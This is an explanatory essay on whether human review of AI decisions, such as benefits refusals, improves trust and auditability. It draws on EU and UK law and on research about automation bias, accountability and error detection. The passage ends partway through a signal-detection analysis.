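# Does human review make AI systems more trusted and easier to audit? The claims and the evidence

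## What human review of AI decisions is, and what trust and auditability mean

In human review of AI decisions, a person examines an AI system's output on a single case and can accept, change or reject it. The technical literature usually calls this human-in-the-loop review. Organisations use it where a wrong answer can deprive somebody of a loan, a job, a correct diagnosis or a benefit payment, and several laws require it. Its supporters commonly say that it makes an AI system more trusted and easier to audit.

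Both statements are hard to test because writers on the subject use the main terms loosely. As Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, "human in the loop" can describe both an annotator who labels training examples whenever a learning system requests them and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, two roles with little in common.

### One application, from data to audit

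Benefits offices already use AI on individual cases. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake reported for Newsweek that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in food-assistance cases. The following case is invented, but its steps are ordinary.

A woman applies for housing support. She enters her rent, her household and her earnings, and the office's software pulls three months of payroll records showing £1,450, £1,450 and £2,300. The AI system calculates an average of £1,733, which is above the income limit of £1,600, and recommends refusal. The recommendation is wrong because the third month included back pay, which doesn't count as income under the office's rules. She attached a letter explaining the back pay.

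The recommendation goes to a reviewer, the member of staff who checks it. The reviewer's screen shows the word "refuse", a confidence score of 91%, a one-line reason ("income above limit") and links to the payroll records and the letter. The reviewer can accept the recommendation or override it, which means deciding differently from the AI. The office, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system), then sends the applicant a notice. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Under this guidance, a notice about a decision in which no person took a meaningful part should include the factors that contributed to the decision, any profiling, any influential data from third parties, and how to challenge the result. A careful office would include much the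 same information in a notice about a reviewed decision.

Meanwhile the software stores an audit trail, which is a time-stamped record of the inputs, the AI output, the reviewer's action and the outcome. Months later an auditor draws this case in a sample and tries to establish whether the decision was right and whether anyone checked it properly.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for the risk of fraud. According to the DWP's description of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, an employee decides on high-risk requests before any payment. The employee does not see the risk score or learn that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in control-group cases to guard against bias. Claimants can appeal in the usual way. But the department approves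 some requests automatically, so employees mainly review requests that the model has flagged and may never see a fraudulent one that it scored as low-risk.

### Approval, supervision and appeal

In the invented case, nothing happens until the reviewer acts. Baum and Laux call this position a gate, meaning that the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. They contrast it with a switch, where the system produces decisions by default and a person can step in to stop or alter them. An older scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the person stops paying attention, applications pile up at level 5 but all go through at level 6.

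People who supervise a running system can switch it off. A supervisor at a benefits office might watch a dashboard, notice that refusals have doubled since a software update, and halt the system without opening any files. Others supervise by reading logs every week. Baum and Laux note that corrections made this way change future decisions but not past ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant role, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and look only at aggregate performance. This scales well, but they notice harm to individuals late.

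Review on appeal begins when the person affected by a decision, such as an applicant or patient, asks for someone to look at it again. The ICO calls this human *intervention* when the original decision was solely automated. It uses human *involvement* for a person's part in making the decision, such as approving it. If that involvement is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated in law. An appeal can undo a particular mistake, which weekly log-reading does not do. But appeals cover only the people who ask, and hardly anyone contests a mistake in their own favour.

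Human review in the strict sense means a person examining one case, and it includes approval and appeal. Supervision is a different activity, and an office can have either without the other. The same employee may also do both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at once.

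Occupying the position does not amount to doing the work. For human involvement to count as meaningful, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the same draft guidance, asks that the person

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
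- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

All this has to happen in every case, before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, makes the same distinction between ceremonial review, meaning formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Baum and Laux go further and argue that a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judgement has become a component of the machine rather than an overseer.

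Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can turn substantive review into ceremonial review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards a decision as in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

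### Whose trust, and trust in what

Trust is willingness to rely on a system or accept its decisions. At least three kinds of people might trust the benefits office. The applicant trusts when she accepts the refusal as probably correct. The reviewer trusts when he presses "accept" without opening her letter. An auditor, regulator or judge trusts when she believes the office's claim that staff check every case and so does less testing of her own.

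Reviewers' trust in the AI and applicants' trust in the decision should not be added together. An applicant's confidence in a reviewed decision rests largely on the belief that the reviewer did not simply trust the machine. A change to the screen that makes reviewers more comfortable with the AI could therefore give applicants less reason for confidence, even if they feel as confident as before.

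Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020) tie trust to risk in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Someone with nothing to lose from a system's behaviour may judge the system but does not, in their sense, trust it. In their example of a credit score, the loan officer risks a borrower who defaults, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. They also insist that people always trust a system to behave in a particular way, and they call this expected behaviour a contract. A benefits applicant, for example, may have no opinion about the model's accuracy and still expect the office to correct obvious mistakes. They also describe trust "by proxy", where an expert's opinion of an AI gives non-experts a reason to rely on it. A line in a decision notice saying that a member of staff has checked the decision seems to affect applicants in much the same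 way.

Researchers can study trust in a system by asking people whether they trust it or by observing what they do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. It found that writers often treat perception, attitude, acceptance and trust as interchangeable, although acceptance concerns a willingness to use AI and an attitude is only an evaluation. What people say can easily differ from what they do. For example, an applicant at a benefits office may tell a researcher that she distrusts the system and still not appeal, because her rent is due and a new application is quicker. She also had no choice about the office's use of AI, so her decision not to appeal is weak evidence of trust.

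Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, an attitude that users grant. The two may not match. Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it and unwarranted if it comes from something else, such as a polished interface. They propose a three-step test.

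1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

The same test applies to human review. Suppose two offices send identical notices stating that a person has checked the decision. In one, reviewers correct most of the AI's mistakes, and in the other they accept everything. If applicants trust both offices equally, their trust comes from the statement in the notice, not from the quality of the review. On the causal definition, that trust is unwarranted at both offices, though it does no harm to applicants at the better one. At the other, people whom the AI has wrongly refused will assume the refusal is sound and miss the deadline to appeal, so more trust leaves them worse off. A rise in trust is therefore an improvement only when the system is trustworthy. Too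 little trust also does harm, because people then reject or ignore a system that would have served them well.

### Auditability, and the complete record of a poor review

An audit is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards fixed in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" for the features of a system and the organisation around it that make such an evaluation possible, such as accessible logs and traceable data. For decisions about individual people, auditability is the extent to which an independent party can reconstruct the decisions and test whether the office made them properly. The paper separates this from transparency, which concerns what information about a system is available, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how it works. Both help an auditor, but an auditor can check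 the housing refusal against the payroll records and the office's rules even if nobody can explain the model.

In auditing, a control is a procedure for preventing or detecting errors, such as a second signature on a large payment, and auditors can test the control itself. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes human oversight as "one important control", and its suggestions include measuring error detection, sampling decision logs and commissioning an independent audit of both the operators and the software. Assurance is an evidence-based conclusion, given to others, that a system or safeguard works as claimed. At the benefits office, the reviewer's check is the control, and the audit trail is part of the evidence of whether it works. The office's own auditors can also offer assurance, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders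 tend not to see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations seldom share the results.

An audit trail can be complete even when the review was poor. Suppose the reviewer in the housing case opened the file at 14:02:10 and pressed "accept" at 14:02:19 without reading the letter. The record would contain the application, the payroll figures, the model version, the recommendation, the confidence score, the reviewer's name, both times and a copy of the notice, but the refusal would still be wrong. The nine-second review would make an auditor suspicious, but if the reviewer had taken a six-minute phone call with the file open, the record would have looked better even though the review was no more thorough. The ICO gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a hiring manager clicks to reject a candidate based on a low automated score. The ICO does not count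 this as meaningful involvement, even though a person made the rejection.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from demonstrating what it looked like at a specific decision. Phiri thinks many organisations can produce a record of an override, but far fewer can establish what the person saw and whether they could still intervene. Royce Priem replied that those two facts exist only at the moment of decision, so later paperwork cannot recover them if the software did not capture them then. These are practitioners' opinions without supporting figures, but the housing case supports them, because the office can establish whether the letter was on the screen only if it logged that at the time.

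### Ten thousand applications

A single case cannot establish whether review works, since any reviewer will sometimes miss a letter. Suppose the office receives 10,000 applications, each with a correct answer of yes or no, and the AI gets 500 of them wrong. It would wrongly refuse some of those 500 applicants and wrongly pay the others. The 5% error rate is chosen for easy arithmetic. For comparison, Blake gives the national payment error rate in the American food-assistance programme as 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. That figure counts both overpayments and underpayments, and it describes the programme as a whole, not any AI.

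On average, one in every twenty recommendations that a reviewer in this office sees is wrong, and nothing marks it as wrong. If reviewers accept every recommendation, the office will have 10,000 completed reviews on file, and all 500 mistakes will remain. Better reviewers will correct some of the 500, and the share they correct is their catch rate. They will probably also change a few of the 9,500 correct recommendations to wrong ones.

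The claim that human review makes AI systems more trusted and easier to audit can now be put as two questions about this office:

- **Trust.** When the office adds human review, do applicants, reviewers and outside parties become more willing to rely on its decisions, and does their trust depend on how many mistakes remain?
- **Auditability.** Does human review leave an independent party better able to reconstruct the 10,000 decisions and to test whether the office made them properly?

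## The case that human review makes AI decisions more trusted and more answerable

Supporters of human review give four reasons. A reviewer can answer for the decision, the affected person has someone to appeal to, the reviewer may know facts the model didn't have, and the review leaves a record. One reason can hold even if another fails. For example, a reviewer who seldom spots mistakes can still hear an appeal, and an office that handles appeals badly may keep excellent records.

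EU law draws on all four. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, restricts decisions that machines make alone. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, regulates "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits (Annex III). The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as having similar but less specific requirements. Colorado and California have also written their own rules.

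### A person who can answer for the decision

If the housing applicant's adviser asks why the office counted back pay as income, the software can print a reason, but nobody can question it further or discipline it for a bad one. The people behind the software can all deny responsibility, since the developer never saw the application and the manager who bought the system didn't write the income rules. A reviewer made this decision, so he can say what he looked at, and his manager can correct him if he looked at too little.

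*Better together* (Corrêa, 2025), an article on oversight and fairness under the AI Act, includes among the main claims for human oversight that giving the task to natural persons creates accountability. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) calls oversight a fundamental safeguard against inappropriate machine judgements about people, though it finds that both laws neglect the quality of that oversight. Supporters can also argue that a reviewer who expects to defend a refusal in front of the applicant's adviser has a reason to read the applicant's letter before deciding.

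Article 26 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers can largely decide how to organise the work. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them, but the article does not require them to tell an applicant who reviewed her case.

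Practitioners give more concrete advice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often produce an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends showing instead a named reviewer, that person's decision-making authority, the events that trigger intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The EDPS checklist of May 2026 suggests that the job description should state explicitly that operators may override the system, and that they should be able to halt it without fear of reprisal. After a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause rather than a scapegoat.

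All this advice assumes that the reviewers held responsible have real influence over the decision. For that to be true, they must have had the time, information and authority to decide differently, and the reasons they give later must be the ones they acted on. A reviewer who works out a justification from the file after a complaint arrives is explaining a decision they didn't really make. The claim about conduct needs separate evidence that reviewers who expect to explain themselves check more carefully than those who don't.

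### Someone to hear an objection

An applicant who disputes an automated refusal by resubmitting the same form will probably get the same answer, because the system receives the same figures. A human reviewer can listen to an explanation that the form has no box for, and can be required to reply. Supporters also value the hearing for its own sake, because even an applicant who loses has had the chance to put her side to someone with the power to change the result.

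Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that an organisation may still automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject* gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

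Benefits decisions will usually depend on the exception for legal authorisation, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a set of data protection guidelines, takes these to include the same three rights. Drawing on the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, it also says that someone with the authority and ability to change the decision should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. In the housing applicant's case, a second official would read the letter.

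*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the GDPR, confirms that meaningful review takes a decision out of the "solely automated" category. An office that has a competent person review every decision therefore moves those decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Applicants then lose that article's right to demand human intervention afterwards and have to rely on whatever ordinary appeal exists. If the reviewer only clicks "accept", the office still needs one of the article's three exceptions and must provide the safeguards. An office can offer both review and appeal, and the EDPS checklist recommends accessible appeals for any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people.

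The ICO says the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved British rules on automated decisions "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. If so, some British applicants will get real human attention only if they challenge a decision.

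The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, that appeared to drop the change. The Council announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU institutions will negotiate next. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

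The value of a right to object depends on who uses it. Suppose 300 of the 500 mistakes among the office's 10,000 applications are wrongful refusals. If one in ten of those applicants appeals, and the office grants every appeal, it corrects 30 mistakes. The argument therefore needs evidence that people learn of the right, that enough of those with a good case exercise it, and that the second look reverses wrong decisions much more often than right ones. The claim about trust also requires evidence that people who know they can reach a person are more willing to accept the decision, including the large majority who never appeal. Experiments on trust can test this.

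### Facts that never reached the model

The model in the housing case took no account of the applicant's letter. A more capable model might have read it, but supporters reply that some facts are not in any document. An applicant may mention by phone that her employer closed last week. An experienced official may know that a local factory pays a year's overtime every March.

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight gives the example of a welfare eligibility system, which should recognise cases that don't fit its preset criteria and pass them to a person. Such cases include income records that conflict with what the applicant declared, or hardship that nobody has documented. The paper also warns that automated systems often fail to detect when a case is beyond their competence. A system that doesn't recognise an unusual case won't refer it to anyone, which is a reason to have people review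 some of the cases it treats as routine.

Article 14 of the AI Act makes oversight a matter of design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, which includes amendments up to July 2026, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. A provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to

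- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for a person to examine each output, but it requires the examination itself only for biometric identification.

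The wording on automation bias is also cautious, requiring that overseers be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. A reviewer can know about this tendency and still accept a wrong recommendation, so a training attendance record is poor evidence that he catches mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* identifies effective oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

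The exception concerns remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

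Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of two checkers would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. But if each checker also rejects 5% of true matches, almost 10% of true matches will fail the double check. Two people who look at the same blurred image beside the same high similarity score will probably make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. The EDPS checklist extends double checking to other decisions with serious effects, such as disciplinary proceedings. It recommends that the reviewers work independently, and that the organisation record how often they disagree and have a documented way to break ties.

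The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large gap because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems. Article 26 retains a weaker safeguard: police who use biometric identification on recorded material in a targeted search may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

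Whether reviewers reduce mistakes depends on their catch rate, *c*, and their false override rate, *f*, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that they wrongly change. At the benefits office, review removes 500*c* mistakes and introduces 9,500*f* new ones. It lowers the total only if

500*c* > 9,500*f*, or *f* < *c*/19.

If reviewers catch 40% of the mistakes, they must wrongly override fewer than about 2.1% of the correct recommendations to reduce the total number of mistakes. With a better AI that gets only 100 of the 10,000 cases wrong, the limit falls to about 0.4%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and an office that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment could reasonably accept more false overrides to prevent wrongful refusals. But the argument about missing facts still depends on a catch rate that is high relative to the false override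 rate. It also depends on reviewers having facts the model lacked, which they won't if they see only the model's inputs and have no time to phone anyone.

### A record of human judgement

When a model decides alone, its logs can show its inputs and outputs. Review adds a person's judgement on the same case, and supporters argue that these judgements become more useful as they accumulate. Suppose 60 applicants attached letters about back pay and reviewers overrode the model's refusal in 40 of those cases. The office would have good reason to suspect a fault in the income calculation and could correct it for everyone, including applicants whose reviewers missed it.

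The EDPS checklist recommends that organisations record and analyse every override and be able to trace each decision to its grounds. It also suggests sampling the decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. At the housing office, this would reveal some wrongful payments, which appeals seldom do.

The AI Act's logging rules are narrower. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who took part in verifying the result. It does not expressly require a benefits system's log to identify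 the reviewer or record the reviewer's reasons.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles or from how people oversee the AI. On this view, a deployer has to deliberately record the human review too.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A deployer that keeps logs for only six months might have none to give an auditor who arrives in the ninth month. IAPP says most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

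A record of human review makes decisions easier to audit only if an auditor can tell from it whether the review was careful or careless. The record should also be compared with the logs of a fully automated system, not with an absence of records. An auditor can often rerun a model on the same inputs but cannot rerun a reviewer's original reasoning. The argument therefore needs evidence that independent parties judge the decisions more accurately with the records of human review than with the system's logs alone.

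### When the AI Act's duties begin

Article 22 of the GDPR is already in force, but Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for the sensitive uses in Annex III on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The new dates are

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits decisions and remote biometric identification;
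- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The legislators' main stated reason was that the technical standards to help providers comply were late, as were the national arrangements for governance and for assessing systems. They also relaxed the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

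These duties will not apply to older systems whose design never significantly changes, such as a credit-scoring model that a bank installs before December 2027. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

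## The case that human review gives false reassurance, and the case for testing it as a control

Critics who think human review gives false reassurance mainly argue that a rule requiring it can do harm if the review doesn't work, because an organisation may then adopt a system it should have fixed or rejected. Other researchers think whether review works depends on how an organisation sets it up. They would treat it as a control, which means stating what the reviewer should achieve and then testing whether the reviewer achieves it.

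### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. According to Green, governments adopt algorithms for accuracy and consistency but worry about errors, bias and rigid treatment of unusual cases. These policies appeal to them because having a person oversee each decision seems to offer the benefits without the risks.

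Green then argues that people cannot reliably do this job. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "accept", and officials with real discretion often use it badly. Green cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were, and American judges who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. None of the seven policies precisely defines "meaningful" input, and Green argues that its usual components don't solve the problem. People allowed to override a system often do so in the wrong cases, explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists after training.

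Green also objects that agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This argument is strong for pure prediction but weaker for the housing case, where the reviewer only has to read a letter that the software ignored. Green's evidence also dates from 2021 or earlier, and it includes an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

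Green also argues that oversight makes bad systems acceptable when it fails but people believe in it. The main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and raises the concerns the court wanted to avoid if it does. One could reply that a score can be one of several factors and affect some sentences without dictating any. Even so, the court relied on judges to discount a bad score, with little evidence that they can.

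Similarly, managers at the benefits office might learn that the model miscounts back pay but launch it anyway because staff check every case. Green would have them repair the model or stop using it.

Oversight policies also shift blame from the people who choose a technology to lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief and the vendors had chosen the technology, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

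Green's last objection is that some uses of algorithms, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if they were accurate, and that excellent reviewers would only make them harder to oppose. Measuring what share of errors reviewers catch can't settle whether these uses are just.

### Evidence before adoption

Green does not want governments to remove human oversight and let algorithms decide alone. The proposal is "institutional oversight", under which an agency has to justify a system before using it in high-stakes decisions:

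1. The agency checks whether the use is acceptable at all, since some uses should be banned outright.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make most of the decisions that need little discretion. People alone should decide where the need for discretion is high and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases people decide by default, and the algorithm has a part only if research shows that it helps them.
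3. It tests whether people can oversee the algorithm, first in experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners.
4. It plans how to monitor the oversight after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
5. It publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body approves or rejects the system.

The last step has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The third step was new, as Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment.

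The proposal also reverses the burden of proof by requiring officials to assume that oversight is ineffective until they have evidence that it works. Walter (2023) recommended much the same rule in a policy brief on the AI Act, with human monitors used only where someone has proved they are effective for the case in question. By 2025 the EDPS had accepted part of the criticism, warning that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

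### Blaming the nearest person

Green's point about blame builds on an older idea from Elish (2019), who argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person working within an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures despite having little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and harms the operator.

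Elish's first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, so they misjudged it. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error.

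The second is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots suddenly had control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped, then sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

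Elish does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong, or that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mainly immediately after a well-publicised accident. Wrongful benefit refusals tend to come to light slowly, so newspapers may be less likely to blame the housing reviewer than they were to blame the pilots. The greater danger is that his employer will blame him, because his name is on every file.

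This complicates the claim that a reviewer makes someone answerable for decisions. The reviewer who took nine seconds can be questioned and disciplined, but if his manager set a target of 300 files a day, disciplining him doesn't remove the cause. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, proposes shifting legal liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shape an AI product before anyone uses it.

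### Deciding what the reviewer is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, explain why lawmakers keep making this mistake. Because machines are better at repetitive tasks and people are better at understanding context, lawmakers assume that a combination will have both strengths. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination creates problems of its own, such as badly timed handovers. American regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before impact. A person may well be better than software at dealing with strange debris on the road, but less than a second is too little time to react.

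Crootof and her co-authors disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, and they take no side on whether a machine or a person should decide. Their complaint is that the law seldom specifies what the person is there to do. They list nine roles that a reviewer might have:

- correcting errors and bias;
- making the system more resilient when things go wrong;
- justifying decisions;
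- respecting the dignity of the people affected;
- being accountable;
- standing in as a sign that someone has dealt with the problem;
- slowing the process down;
- keeping a human job in existence, which they call the "warm body" role;
- acting as an interface between the system and its users.

One reviewer may do well in some of these roles and badly in others. An official who listens patiently to the housing applicant and explains the refusal has treated her with respect, even if he fails to notice the back pay. A low catch rate would be a serious failing if the office had hired him to correct errors, but much less serious if it had hired him to explain decisions. The roles can also conflict, since long conversations with applicants at the benefits office would leave less time for checking files. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers state the reviewer's role and then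 regulate the person and the machine as one system, as they already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from a single purpose, reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

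Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The housing reviewer has it if his override changes the notice the applicant receives. He lacks it if the software ignores overrides or sends the refusal before he can realistically respond. The paper uses the term "pseudo-option" for a button that appears to do something but doesn't.

He also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to act well. He needs to see the letter, know that back pay doesn't count as income, and know that the software averages whatever the payroll records show, but he doesn't need to understand every detail of the model. Sterz and colleagues point out that the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do includes interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input. In the housing case, the mistake came from the input.

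Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. A reviewer on his 250th file of the day may know that he should open the attachments and still not do it. Reliable systems make this worse, because after weeks in which every recommendation he checked was right, he may stop checking. Psychologists call this habit "learned carelessness".

The last condition is that the reviewer wants to do the job properly. A malicious reviewer does not meet it, such as a racist who overrides good decisions about minority applicants. Ordinary incentives can also weaken a reviewer's motivation. If the office requires a written report for every override but none for an acceptance, an unsure reviewer has a reason to accept. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions,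 but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. This gives a way to identify a moral crumple zone. If the reviewer lacked real power, knowledge or self-control, he was not responsible for the wrongful refusal, whatever his job description says. If he had all three, he shares responsibility with any manager who also had them. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. People overseeing a drone who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with its crash than those who had one. The finding concerns how overseers see themselves, and the public might still blame them.

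The conditions can help explain why review fails, but meeting them doesn't prove that it works. An overseer needs "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much is sufficient because this varies with the setting. An office could conclude that its reviewers meet all four conditions and still not know how many mistakes they catch.

### Telling wrong recommendations from right ones

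In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat error detection as central to human oversight and propose studying it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present. The theory separates two qualities that a count of overrides mixes. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same evidence.

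In the textbook version, each recommendation gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. For correct recommendations, suspicion follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong ones the distribution has the same spread but a higher mean, *d*, which is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer overrides when suspicion exceeds a threshold, *k*. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the catch rate *c* and the false override rate *f* are

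*c* = 1 − Φ(*k* − *d*) and *f* = 1 − Φ(*k*).

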